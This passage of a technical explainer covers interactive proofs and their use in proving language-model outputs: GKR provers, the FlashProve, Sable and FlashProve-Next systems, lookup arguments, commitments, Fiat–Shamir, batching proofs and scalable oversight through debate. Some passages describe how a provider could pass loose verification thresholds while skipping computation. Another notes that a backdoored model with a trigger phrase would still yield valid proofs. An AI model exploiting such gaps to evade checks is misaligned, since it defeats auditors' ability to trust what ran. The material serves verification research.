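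For any other log-space uniform circuit, the verifier asks the prover for the values of the wiring predicates. The prover could lie, but these values can be computed with logarithmic memory, so the prover can use the protocol from the first stage to prove them correct.

The verifier can still check a circuit with no short description if it does some work in advance. The points at which it needs the wiring predicates depend only on its own random choices, so it can choose them and evaluate the predicates before it knows the input. This takes time polynomial in S, but the result it stores is short. It can use that result for only one proof, because the interaction reveals the random choices to the prover. Thaler reduces the preparation for circuits that apply the same irregular sub-circuit to many pieces of data, such as the rows of a database. The verifier then prepares for only one copy of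 the sub-circuit, regardless of the number of rows.

Depth matters because the reductions happen one after another, and the verifier takes part in every one. A layer of a million gates takes the verifier only twice as much work as a layer of a thousand, since the labels are twice as long, but adding a second layer of the same size doubles the work. The protocol therefore suits computations that many processors could finish quickly in parallel. If the size is polynomial in n and the depth is at most a power of log n, the verifier runs in almost linear time. If the depth is close to the size, the verifier saves memory but no time, and deep computations need other protocols.

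### A prover that runs in linear time

A running time that is polynomial in S can still be very long. In the original protocol, the sum for each layer also runs over the labels of that layer's own gates, so it has 3s variables if neighbouring layers each have 2^s gates. A prover that goes through every term needs time proportional to the cube of the number of gates in the layer. For a layer with a million gates, that is about 10^18 terms.

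Nearly all of those terms are 0, because a wiring predicate is nonzero only where a gate exists. Cormode and colleagues observed that each gate contributes to only one term of the sum in each round, so the prover can go through the gates instead of the terms. They also replaced the original protocol's higher-degree extensions with multilinear ones. These changes reduced the prover's time to S log S. Their program was the first implementation of the protocol, but the prover was still the bottleneck. According to Thaler, the extra log S factor slows the prover by well over a factor of ten, even for circuits with a few million gates.

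The factor remains because the prover goes through all the gates in every round. A full table halves after each round of sumcheck, but a mostly empty one doesn't, because its few nonzero entries rarely combine.

Thaler removed the extra factor for circuits with regular wiring by summing over the labels of one layer only, as in the worked example. Every entry of the table can then be nonzero, and the table halves each round. In experiments on matrix multiplication and on counting the distinct items in a data stream, the new prover was 200 to 250 times faster than the earlier implementation. It took less than ten times as long as a C++ program that evaluated the same circuit without proving anything. On a graphics processor, the prover ran about 30 times faster still, which made it faster than the C++ program on an ordinary processor.

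These comparisons take the circuit as given, but the circuit can be far larger than the original task. To count distinct items, for example, the circuit has to test whether each item's count is zero. Arithmetic modulo a prime q has no direct test for this, so the circuit raises the count to the power q − 1, which gives 0 for 0 and 1 for every other number. With q = 2^61 − 1, this takes about 60 layers of multiplications, while an ordinary processor can test for zero in one instruction.

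Xie and colleagues achieved linear time for every layered circuit, however irregular its wiring. They split the sum over b and c into two stages. For the multiplication gates, it can be written as

Σ Vᵢ₊₁(b) · H(b), where H(b) = Σ multᵢ(z, b, c) · Vᵢ₊₁(c),

with the first sum over b and the second over c. The prover builds a table for H in a single pass through the gates: a gate with label a and inputs b and c adds β(z, a) · Vᵢ₊₁(c) to entry b. The first s rounds of sumcheck then involve only two full tables, for Vᵢ₊₁ and H, which halve every round. Once the verifier's random values have replaced b, the prover makes another pass through the gates to build a table indexed by c, and the last s rounds work in the same way. Addition gates need only small changes.

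Libra adds cryptography that lets the prover keep part of the input secret, which makes it an argument instead of an interactive proof in the strict sense. For a computation with 511 evaluations of the hash function SHA-256, Libra took 201 seconds to produce a 51-kilobyte proof, and the verifier needed 0.71 seconds. The six other systems in the comparison took between 360 and 3,199 seconds to produce a proof. Irregular wiring no longer slows the prover by more than a constant factor, but if the circuit has no short description, the verifier must still read all of it.

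### What an accepted proof establishes

When the verifier accepts, it has strong evidence that this circuit gave this output on this one input. The wiring predicates describe the circuit, the first claim depends on the output, and the last claim depends on the input. If any of the three were different, the claims would be inconsistent, except with a small probability bounded by the soundness error.

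For the three-input network N from the beginning, a proof that N(1, 1, 0) = 5 gives the verifier no information about N(1, 0, 1), which is 10. With the weights written into the wiring, N's five layers take five reductions. The verifier then adds a zero to the input to make four entries, and the extension of (1, 1, 0, 0) is 1 − x. For the input (1, 0, 1), the extension is 1 − y. The wiring predicates stay the same but the gate values change, so the prover has to fill in every table again and answer a new series of challenges.

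## How is one output of a neural network proved, and at what cost?

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer of the model multiplies these lists by large matrices of weights and applies simpler operations between the products. The final output is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model either takes the token with the highest score (*greedy* choice) or draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

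Matrix products make up most of this arithmetic, and sumcheck handles them with very little computation. The simpler operations between them are harder to prove, because a finite field has no rounding or ordinary division. The client also rarely has the weights, which many providers keep secret. In 2026, proving one reply took roughly 40 to 95 times as long as producing it, and most of that time went to the operations between the matrix products.

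### Matrix products

A verifier that holds the matrices A, B and C can use Freivalds's check to test whether C = AB. How much work this saves depends on the shapes of the matrices.

In a language model, A has one row for each token and B holds weights. With one token, computing the product and checking it each take one multiplication per weight. With 4,096 tokens, computing takes 4,096 multiplications per weight, while the check still takes little more than one. It is therefore more efficient to wait until a reply is complete, when the prover can process all the reply's tokens together, as a model does when it first reads a prompt. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve, Anthropic's system for proving language model outputs, works this way.

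Freivalds's check still requires the verifier to read every weight and every intermediate matrix. Thaler's sumcheck for matrix products avoids this. Write the row and column numbers as strings of bits, and let A, B and C also stand for the multilinear extensions of the three matrices. Then

C(i, j) = Σ A(i, k) · B(k, j),

where the sum runs over all 0/1 labels k. At 0/1 points this is the definition of the matrix product and, like GKR's layer equation, it holds at every other point too. Sumcheck can therefore replace a claim about C at one point with one claim about A and one about B.

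For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The extensions are

- A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
- B(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y
- C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

Suppose the verifier has picked the point (2, 3), where C equals 100, or 3 modulo 97. The label k has one bit, so sumcheck takes one round. The prover sends the polynomial A(2, t) · B(t, 3) = (5 + t)(8 + 2t) = 40 + 18t + 2t². Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60, which add up to 100. The verifier picks t = 4, where the polynomial equals 144. The verifier now needs A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16, whose product is 144.

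The claim about A concerns the previous layer's output, so the prover passes the claim back to that layer, as in GKR. The prover has to support the claim about B, which concerns the weights, in another way.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, sumcheck takes 12 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each. The schoolbook product takes about 69 billion multiplications. To prove the result, the prover uses the verifier's point to combine the rows of A into a single row and the columns of B into a single column, then runs sumcheck on those two lists. This takes about 34 million multiplications, or 0.05% of the original work. The general GKR protocol would use a circuit with a gate for each of the 69 billion multiplications.

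### Whole numbers instead of floating point

A proof needs a function with exactly one correct output, but graphics processors usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In the common 64-bit format, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that a language model's results also vary with the program that multiplies the matrices and with the shape of the batch it processes. A tiny difference can change which token has the highest score, and that token can change the tokens after it.

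Sable, the system Solberg presents, replaces the model with a function on integers. The numbers that pass between layers have 24 bits, and the matrix products take 8-bit inputs. Reducing the number of bits in this way is called *quantization*. Scale factors are powers of two, so rescaling a number means shifting its bits. Fixed rules determine every rounding step and every choice of token. A program converts the original weights into this integer form.

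The integers must then fit in the field. Sable uses a prime just below 2^31 because each field element fits in one 32-bit word and a processor can multiply it quickly. A sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29, which leaves little room below the prime. If a sum exceeded the prime, an equation could hold in the field without holding for ordinary integers, and a prover could use this to change the computation. Solberg therefore attaches a bound to each number and proves that no equation in the system can wrap around.

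Without the bounds, a prover could round incorrectly and still pass the check. Suppose a step divides 35 by 16 and rounds down. The prover supplies the quotient 2 and the remainder 3, so no division circuit is needed, and the verifier checks that 35 = 16 · 2 + 3 and that the remainder is between 0 and 15. If the arithmetic is modulo 97, a quotient of 8 and a remainder of 4 also pass, because 16 · 8 + 4 = 132 = 35 + 97. If the quotient must also be between 0 and 5, the right-hand side is at most 95, so only the true quotient and remainder pass.

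### Lookup tables

An activation function, an exponential or a range condition such as "between 0 and 15" would take many gates to express through additions and multiplications, so provers use tables instead. A table lists all permitted values, or all inputs of a function with their outputs, and the prover shows that every value or input-output pair it used appears in the table.

The method that Sable uses for this, LogUp, turns the question into an equation between fractions. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover used the values 1, 1 and 3. The prover states how often each entry occurs: never, twice, never and once. The verifier picks a random field element X and tests whether

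1/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 3) = 2/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 3).

If the prover had used a 5, the left-hand side would contain 1/(X − 5), and no list of counts could produce that term on the right. The two sides would then agree for only a few values of X. For a table of inputs and outputs, the verifier first combines each row into a single number using random multipliers.

Adding up the fractions for billions of lookups is a large computation, but it is well suited to GKR because a shallow tree of gates can do it. Each gate adds two fractions by the usual rule, a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/(bd), so a billion fractions need only about 30 layers.

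LogUp fails if one false value occurs too often. Modulo 97, for example, a prover that used the false value 5 exactly 97 times would add 97/(X − 5), which is 0, to the left-hand side. For a 16,384-token text, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, requires about 7 × 10^11 lookups, more than 300 times Sable's prime. Sable therefore divides the lookups into groups of at most 2^30 and keeps separate counts for each group.

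Tables and rounding are enough to handle the parts of a language model that are not matrix products. *Softmax*, for example, turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The prover can subtract the largest score from every score, look up the exponential of each result, add the exponentials and divide each one by the total, using a quotient and remainder as before.

### Values the verifier never sees

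The prover supplies the quotients, remainders and looked-up values as extra numbers. It must fix them before the verifier picks X, or it could choose false values that satisfy the equation at that X. The original GKR protocol needs no such extra numbers, because the input determines the values in every layer.

The prover fixes these numbers and the weights by publishing a *commitment*, a short string that prevents it from changing them later. Commitments usually rely on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. Different data can give the same string, but nobody knows how to find an example. In a *Merkle tree*, the prover hashes the entries of a table, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string, the root, remains. To reveal one entry out of a billion, the prover sends the entry and about 30 hashes, from which the verifier recomputes the root.

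A Merkle tree alone can't support a claim such as B(4, 3) = 16, because the value of an extension at a random point depends on every entry. The prover therefore commits to a longer, redundant version of the table, called a *Reed–Solomon code*. It treats the n entries as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at 2n points. Two different tables give polynomials that agree at fewer than n points, so their encoded lists differ in more than half of their positions.

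To prove the value of an extension, the prover halves the table once for each variable, using a new random value from the verifier each time, much as it does in sumcheck. It commits to an encoded list for each shorter table. The verifier opens random positions in these lists, without ever reading the whole table, and checks that each opened entry in a shorter list follows from two entries in the longer one. If the claimed value is false, this relation must fail in many places, so a moderate number of openings will almost certainly reveal a failure.

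This part takes a lot of time and memory. For the 16,384-token text, Solberg counts about 6 × 10^11 committed numbers. Each has to be encoded and hashed, and many also need a lookup. Multiplying by the weights takes about 5 × 10^14 operations, nearly a thousand for each committed number, but graphics processors do these multiplications extremely fast and sumcheck adds little work. The data doesn't fit in the computer's memory, so Sable processes the model one layer at a time, in two passes, and recomputes numbers it has no room to store.

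### Removing the interaction

A provider can't run an interactive proof with every client who might later want to check a reply. The *Fiat–Shamir* method replaces the verifier's random values with hashes. After each message, the prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge, so it can't know the challenge before it has fixed the message. The finished proof is a single file that anyone can check at any time by recomputing the hashes.

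A cheating prover can now retry in private, so the soundness error must be small enough that cheating is unlikely to succeed even after many attempts. Solberg calculates an error of 2^−103 for each round of Sable's protocol, including the effect of a puzzle of about 2^30 hash computations that makes retrying take more computation. A cheating prover that computed 2^60 hashes would have roughly a 2^−43 chance of succeeding, or about one in nine trillion.

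Such calculations treat the hash function as truly random. Work in 2025 showed that applying Fiat–Shamir to GKR can lose soundness.

The table shows how each part of the proof limits the cheating provers against which it is sound.

| Part of the proof | Sound against |
|---|---|
| Freivalds's check, sumcheck and GKR, with a live verifier that can read the input and the weights | Every prover |
| LogUp, after the prover has fixed the looked-up values | Every prover |
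| Commitments | Provers that cannot find two inputs with the same hash |
| Fiat–Shamir | Provers with bounded computing power, if the hash function behaves like a random one |

A cheating prover will attack the weakest part of a system, so a system that uses commitments or Fiat–Shamir is an argument, even though most of its protocol is sumcheck.

### The exact claim

Solberg writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where F is the integer function, W is the weights, x is the prompt, r is a random seed and y is the reply. A public commitment fixes the weights in advance. The model takes its random numbers from r when it doesn't choose greedily.

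The server must not choose r, because a model that draws its tokens at random can give many different replies to the same prompt. A server that chose the seed could generate a thousand replies, each with a valid proof, and select which one to send. In Sable, the seed depends on a number that the client sends. To draw a token, the function places the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and takes the token whose segment contains the random number.

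The proof has to show that the prover holds weights that match the commitment and produce the reply, not just that such weights exist. A hash is much shorter than a set of weights, so vast numbers of possible weights share the same commitment, and for almost any reply, some of them would probably produce it. Proving that they exist would therefore show little. A prover that holds matching weights must hold the original ones, because finding others would mean breaking the hash function. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also requires proof that the prover holds the weights, a property called *knowledge soundness*, for the same reason.

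### Two provers of November 2026

The first provers for neural networks handled much smaller models. Solberg traces them from zkCNN, which used sumcheck for the convolutions in image-recognition networks, to zkLLM, which could prove a run of a language model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Both language model systems used fields large enough that values don't wrap around, but multiplication in such fields is slow. They also approximated functions such as softmax without defining exactly which integer function the server should run.

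Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Its test model was Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick, a *mixture of experts*, which uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Sable appeared in the same month. The table combines Solberg's measurements of Sable with figures for FlashProve from Solberg and from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

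| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Weights, in billions | 400, of which about 17 per token | 32, all used for every token |
| Hardware | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
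| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 141 MB |
| Verification | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one core |
| Greedy token differs from the 16-bit model's | 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of texts | 13.7% of positions |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads have different baselines. Pogorelec reports FlashProve's overhead relative to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, which ran Maverick in 8-bit floating point on eight H100 processors. Sable's overhead is relative to Solberg's own program for running the integer function. A slower baseline makes an overhead look smaller, so we can't tell from the table which prover is more efficient. Solberg's comparison of time per token and per weight in use is more direct. By that measure, FlashProve takes about as long as Sable does on Qwen2.5-32B, and between a sixth and an eleventh as long as Sable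 does on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

Either overhead is too high for most services to prove every reply. At 72 times the computation of inference, a provider would need 72 processors generating proofs for each one serving clients. A single proof is affordable, however. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents.

#### FlashProve

The speed of 110 tokens per second applies to batches of 24 requests, each with 1,024 tokens. Razzaq reports that a batch takes about 221 to 226 seconds, so a client waits almost four minutes for a proof. Proving a single request takes about one minute, but the speed drops to 17 tokens per second. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only system to prove Maverick before FlashProve needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's batch speed, 1,000 tokens take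 about nine seconds.

Much of the gain comes from Maverick's design, because the prover works only with the 17 billion weights used for each token. One processor with 80 GB of memory is enough, because it loads the weights from main memory one layer at a time. Committing to the model takes 39 minutes and is done only once. The client downloads a 6.5 MB commitment and one proof per request. It never needs the weights, which take up about 200 GB in the 4-bit version that Anthropic used.

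The proof is *zero-knowledge*, meaning it reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. Each proof opens a few positions in the encoded weights, which uses up some of the random padding that hides them. The padding lasts for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new commitment.

According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers one token by default. It shows that this token is the model's greedy choice after the text in the window. The 110 tokens per second therefore count the tokens that the prover processes, nearly all of which are context. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than greedy choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if a server cuts a reply short, the proof is valid for the shorter reply. These checks are narrower than news reports suggest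 when they describe FlashProve as proof that a given model wrote a given reply. A one-token proof may be good evidence that a provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model, since the server needs the right weights to produce it. It is much weaker evidence that nobody altered the rest of the reply.

Anthropic's researchers proved the protocol complete, sound and zero-knowledge in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. One reason, according to Constantin, is that Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The researchers also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only claims the soundness theorem covers. A faster verifier in C++ agreed with it on every test proof.

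Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code are three versions of the system, and that Anthropic doesn't promise that they match. Someone still has to check that the Lean statements express the intended claims. The prover hasn't been formally verified. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could fail on true claims or leak information about the weights. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

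#### Sable

A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including every generated token, the random sampling and the stopping rule. It can also cover longer texts, but these take more time per token. Four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens take 253 seconds to prove, while one sequence of 16,384 tokens, the same total, takes 398. Tokens in the longer sequence have more earlier tokens to attend to, and this part of the work grows with the square of the length.

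Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret set of weights. The system suits models whose weights are already public, and auditors who can handle a 141 MB file. Anyone can recompute the commitment from an open model's published weights and confirm that it belongs to that model. For other clients, Solberg plans a second, much shorter proof that a verifier accepted the first one, but only parts of it exist so far.

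Making the claim exact reduces accuracy. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the integer function's greedy token matches that of the original 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Its *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, is 8.3% higher, and about a third of this increase comes from using 8-bit numbers in attention. At this match rate, texts generated by the two versions from the same prompt would soon diverge, though the integer version's text need not be worse. Solberg improved the conversion for two Qwen3 models, whose integer versions score within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

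A valid proof shows only what the integer version of the model produced, so a server that runs the original floating-point model and sends its output will often be unable to prove that output. The provider has to serve the integer version, and clients have to judge whether it is good enough.

### Tolerating some errors

Song objects to integer functions because providers don't run them. FlashProve-Next leaves the floating-point model unchanged. The provider records intermediate results while it serves a reply and commits to them afterwards, and Fiat–Shamir selects random blocks of the computation. The prover then shows that each selected block's output is close enough to the correct result for that block's recorded input. Rounding errors can't build up across blocks because each comparison covers only one.

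An accepted proof therefore shows only that the share of faulty computation and the share of tokens that violate the sampling rule are below public thresholds, both 0.5 by default. With these defaults, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every reply, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass.

The threshold determines the number of samples. If half of the work is faulty, one random sample misses the fault with probability 1/2, and 105 samples all miss it with probability 2^−105. A provider that tried 2^64 times would succeed with probability about 2^−41. FlashProve-Next takes 105 samples from each of three groups. With a threshold of 0.1, it would need 691 from each, or about 6.6 times as much proving work.

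Song chose the default because common ways of saving money affect most of the computation. A provider that switches to a smaller model gets every block wrong, and one that reduces the precision of all matrix products gets most blocks wrong. But some shortcuts escape detection. By Song's estimate, a provider could avoid about 70% of the work on the earlier text by setting its internal numbers to zero after the first few layers, and only about 4% of the computation would count as faulty. Song considers this too unusual to expect in practice, and nobody has measured how it affects the replies.

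FlashProve-Next is also at an earlier stage. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many weights as Qwen2.5-32B, took 450 seconds. FlashProve-Next's approach may be enough for a client who wants to know whether a provider is saving money on the model. But unlike a proof of y = F(W, x, r), it can't rule out that someone changed a "no" to a "yes" in an otherwise honest reply.

### True, safe and good

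*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an important use for these proofs. They would let an auditor or a user check whether the running model is the one that outside evaluators tested, or a modified version to which the results no longer apply. How useful this check is depends on how good the evaluation was. A provider could also prove that its model reached a certain score on a benchmark, but the score is informative only if the questions are well chosen.

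If a model replies that Sydney is the capital of Australia, or gives instructions for making a poison, the provider can prove that the model produced that reply as easily as it could for a correct and harmless one. This is because F describes how to compute a reply from the weights and doesn't require the reply to be true or safe.

The commitment fixes the model's weights, and each proof shows that the provider used them, but neither shows that the model behaves well. A developer could train a model to behave badly whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, commit to its weights and still give every client a valid proof. Clients who never used the phrase would see only good replies.

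A proof for one prompt does not prove the model's output on any other. FlashProve's commitment lasts for about 16 million requests, but even a client with a valid proof for every one of them would have no proof of how the model answers the next prompt.

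## Which computations can a polynomial-time prover certify to a much faster verifier?

Language models suit GKR because their circuits are shallow, but many computations don't have shallow circuits. Some are long chains in which each step needs the result of the one before. Others depend on answers that no circuit describes, such as an expert's judgement or an entry in a database. Work since 2016 has extended doubly-efficient proofs to some computations of both kinds.

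### Long computations with little memory

Suppose a server applies a hash function 2^36 times (about 69 billion), starting with a given string and hashing each result to get the next. A circuit that follows this computation has at least one layer per step, so the GKR verifier would save no time.

The hash chain needs very little memory, though. A program's *configuration* is everything it holds in memory at one moment, which here is little more than the latest hash, perhaps 256 bits. Because of this, GKR can be applied to the shallow circuit that repeatedly squares the matrix of possible steps between configurations. But a program with S bits of memory has 2^S possible configurations, so the matrix for the hash chain would have 2^256 rows. Chen and colleagues note that when GKR is used this way, the verifier runs in time polynomial in S, but the prover takes time 2^O(S). The prover therefore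 runs in polynomial time only if S is logarithmic in the input length.

*Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum, 2026) starts from a far simpler protocol. The prover sends the configuration at the midpoint of the computation, the verifier picks one of the two halves at random, and they repeat this on the chosen half. After 36 rounds only one step is left, and the verifier runs it. The honest prover does little more than run the computation. But a cheating prover can ensure that only one half is false in each round. The verifier then catches it only by picking the false half every time, which happens with probability 1/2^36, so the protocol is as weak as the random path through a circuit.

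### Proving many claims for little more than the price of one

The prover divides the chain into 64 pieces and sends the 63 configurations between them, which turns the claim about 2^36 steps into 64 claims about 2^30 steps each. If the final result is false, at least one of these claims is false, but perhaps only one. A verifier that checks 10 random pieces would miss a single false claim with probability 54/64, about 84%. If half of the claims were false, it would miss all of them with probability less than 1 in 1,000.

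*Batching* protocols use this difference. They add conditions on the intermediate results of all the claims, so that one false claim makes many claims fail, and then keep only a small random selection of the claims. The prover and verifier repeat this until a few claims are left, then divide each into shorter pieces and start again.

*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020; first presented in 2016) uses batching to handle long computations. The proofs it batches are *unambiguous*, meaning that at each point in the conversation, only one answer leaves the prover a real chance of convincing the verifier. GKR has this property. Each claim therefore has only one acceptable set of answers, and the added conditions can refer to that set.

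*Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) greatly shortens the conversation needed to prove k claims together. Its length grows with a power of log k, whereas in the earlier method it grew at least in proportion to k. The paper also cites evidence that some restriction like unambiguity is necessary. If a problem in NP had an equally efficient batch proof, it would also have a proof that hides which of several certificates the prover holds, even from a verifier with unlimited computing power. Researchers doubt that every problem in NP has such a proof.

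The table shows how long a computation can take if it uses polynomial memory, the prover's time is polynomial in T, and the verifier's is polynomial in n. Logarithms are base 2.

| Result | Running time T | Example: n = 2^20, leaving constants aside |
|---|---|---|
| Reingold and colleagues, 2016 | n^O((log n)^δ), for a small δ | 2^27 if δ = 0.1 |
| Berger and colleagues, 2025 | n^O(√(log n / log log n)) | 2^43 |
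| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | n^O(log n) | 2^400 |
| Full doubly-efficient IP = PSPACE (open) | 2^poly(n) | 2^1,048,576 with n bits of memory |

### Checksums and a proximity test

Chen and colleagues batch computations directly, instead of batching proofs about them as the earlier protocols do, which makes their construction simpler. Their protocol handles k claims at once, each saying that the program goes from one given configuration to another in T steps.

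Imagine a table with one row for each claim, containing the configurations at λ evenly spaced points of the computation. Since the program is deterministic, its starting configuration determines the true row, even if the claimed end is false. The verifier never sees the whole table. The protocol has four steps:

1. **Checksums.** For each column, the prover sends a short list of numbers computed from all k entries. Any two tables with the same checksums differ in at least 2d + 1 rows, where d is a number chosen in advance.
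2. **Shorter computations.** Neighbouring entries in the table form kλ claims about T/λ steps each. The two parties run the whole protocol on these claims. As the verifier can't see the entries, it ends up with a condition on the table that it can't check yet.
3. **Proximity test.** The prover shows that the true table is close to one that matches the checksums and satisfies the condition. This leaves about k/d rows to check and a new condition on them.
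4. **Fewer claims.** The two parties run the protocol on the k/d remaining claims, together with the new condition.

The third step uses an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input. The test catches an input only if many entries would have to change to give it the required property. An input with a single wrong entry could pass, so the first two steps must ensure that if the claim is false, the true table is far from having the property.

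A column of four numbers modulo 97 shows how the checksums help. Suppose d = 1 and the true entries are 5, 8, 2 and 9. The two checksums are the sum of the entries, 24, and the sum of each entry multiplied by its position, 63. Two different columns with the same checksums must differ in at least three places, because two changes that cancel in the first sum can't cancel in the second.

Suppose a cheating prover sends 25 and 66, which exceed the true checksums by 1 and 3. Among columns that differ from the true one in at most one entry, only one matches these checksums, and its third entry is 3 instead of 2. Sending them therefore commits the prover to that false entry. If the prover sends 25 and 73 instead, the differences are 1 and 10. A single change would then have to be in the tenth entry, but the column has only four, so no such column matches.

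The same two cases arise for the whole table. If no table within d rows of the true one matches the checksums, the true table is far from the property. Otherwise exactly one such table matches, and it contains a false claim about some shorter piece. The second step then produces a condition that this table almost certainly fails. Because no other nearby table matches the checksums, the true table is again far from the property, and the proximity test leaves a false claim about far fewer rows.

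When the pieces are only a few steps long, a shallow circuit can check them all, so the parties use GKR. The prover sends the whole table instead of checksums when only a few claims are left.

Each run of the protocol starts two others, one with shorter computations and one with fewer claims. For the hash chain with λ = d = 64, six divisions reduce 2^36 steps to one, and the recursion ends in 132 runs of GKR. Setting λ = 2 would require 36 divisions and about 10^19 runs. Setting λ = 2^18 would require only two runs, but the checksums would take up about as much space as λ² = 2^36 configurations, one for every step of the chain.

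The best balance is λ = 2^√(log T), which makes the verifier's time polynomial in S and 2^√(log T). If T = n^(log n), then √(log T) = log n and 2^√(log T) = n, so the verifier's time is polynomial in n. Rothblum independently found a protocol with a similar bound.

### How far this is from a full result

A computation with polynomial memory can run for a number of steps T as large as 2^poly(n) before it repeats a configuration. A full doubly-efficient IP = PSPACE would cover all of these computations, with a prover that runs in time polynomial in T and a verifier that runs in time polynomial in n. The verifier's time would have to grow as a power of log T instead of as 2^√(log T). For T = 2^n with n = 10,000, log T is 10,000, but 2^√(log T) is 2^100.

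Using batch proofs as a ready-made component can't easily close this gap. Suppose each division into polynomially many pieces doubles the length of the conversation. If T grows faster than n^O(log n), the number of divisions grows faster than log n, and repeated doubling makes the conversation longer than any polynomial. Chen and colleagues conclude that this approach would need a batch proof of k claims that is barely longer than the proof of one. They expect such a batch proof to be hard to construct and consider their direct method more promising.

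Cryptography removes the difficulty, but the resulting protocols are sound only against provers with bounded computing power. Joe Kilian's 1992 argument already has a verifier whose time depends on a power of log T, and it relies on the same kind of hash function as a Merkle tree. Rothblum assumes only a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The verifier's time is proportional to S + n, apart from powers of log T and a security parameter. No known protocol that is sound against every prover achieves this.

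Goldreich shows that any problem that has a proof with a polynomial-time prover and an almost-linear-time verifier can be solved with almost linear memory. The conversation is short, so a program can go through every possible conversation in turn and reuse the same memory. Problems that require about n² bits of memory therefore have no such proof. The 2016 protocol covers polynomial-time computations that use less than about √n bits of memory, and Goldreich lists the range between √n and n bits as an open problem.

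### When part of the computation is a black box

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses. A program could ask a lawyer about each clause and combine the answers, but this would take the lawyer days. A model that predicts the lawyer's answers well could act as the prover, and the verifier would ask the lawyer only a few questions. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for checks like this so that people can supervise AI systems on tasks too long to check in full.

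The lawyer is an example of an *oracle*, a function that a computation can query without access to its inner workings. A database or a laboratory test can also be an oracle. A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold for every oracle.

GKR and the protocol behind IP = PSPACE don't relativize, meaning they don't carry over to computations that can query an arbitrary oracle, such as a lawyer's judgement. Both use sumcheck, which needs a polynomial for every gate, and an oracle gate doesn't come with one. The multilinear extension of the oracle's answers is such a polynomial, but if the questions are 100 bits long, its value at a random point depends on all 2^100 answers.

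*The known protocols do not relativize, and no general protocol can.* Relative to a random oracle, which gives each question an independent random answer, some problems even in coNP have no interactive proofs, according to results from 1988 and 1994 cited in *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026). Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a more specific result in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024). For every reasonable time bound t, there are t-step computations with a random oracle that a verifier can check only by making a number of queries proportional to t. This holds even if the verifier may compute for much longer than t steps and the protocol only has to be sound against bounded provers.

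To see why, suppose a computation asks the oracle 1,000 fixed yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. A cheating prover picks one question at random, pretends the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise follows the honest strategy, so it claims a false output. Unless the verifier asks the oracle that question, it sees exactly what it would see in an honest proof about an oracle that differs only in that answer. If the verifier asks 100 questions and always accepts honest proofs, it accepts the false output at least 90% of the time. Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help, because the cheating prover needs no more than the honest one.

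Any protocol that saves questions must therefore assume something more about the provers, the computation or the oracle.

### Debate between two provers

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two provers defend different outputs, and the verifier decides between them. In the protocol that halves a computation at random, a verifier with only one prover has to guess which half contains the lie. A second prover that has run the computation honestly knows the true midpoint and can identify the false half.

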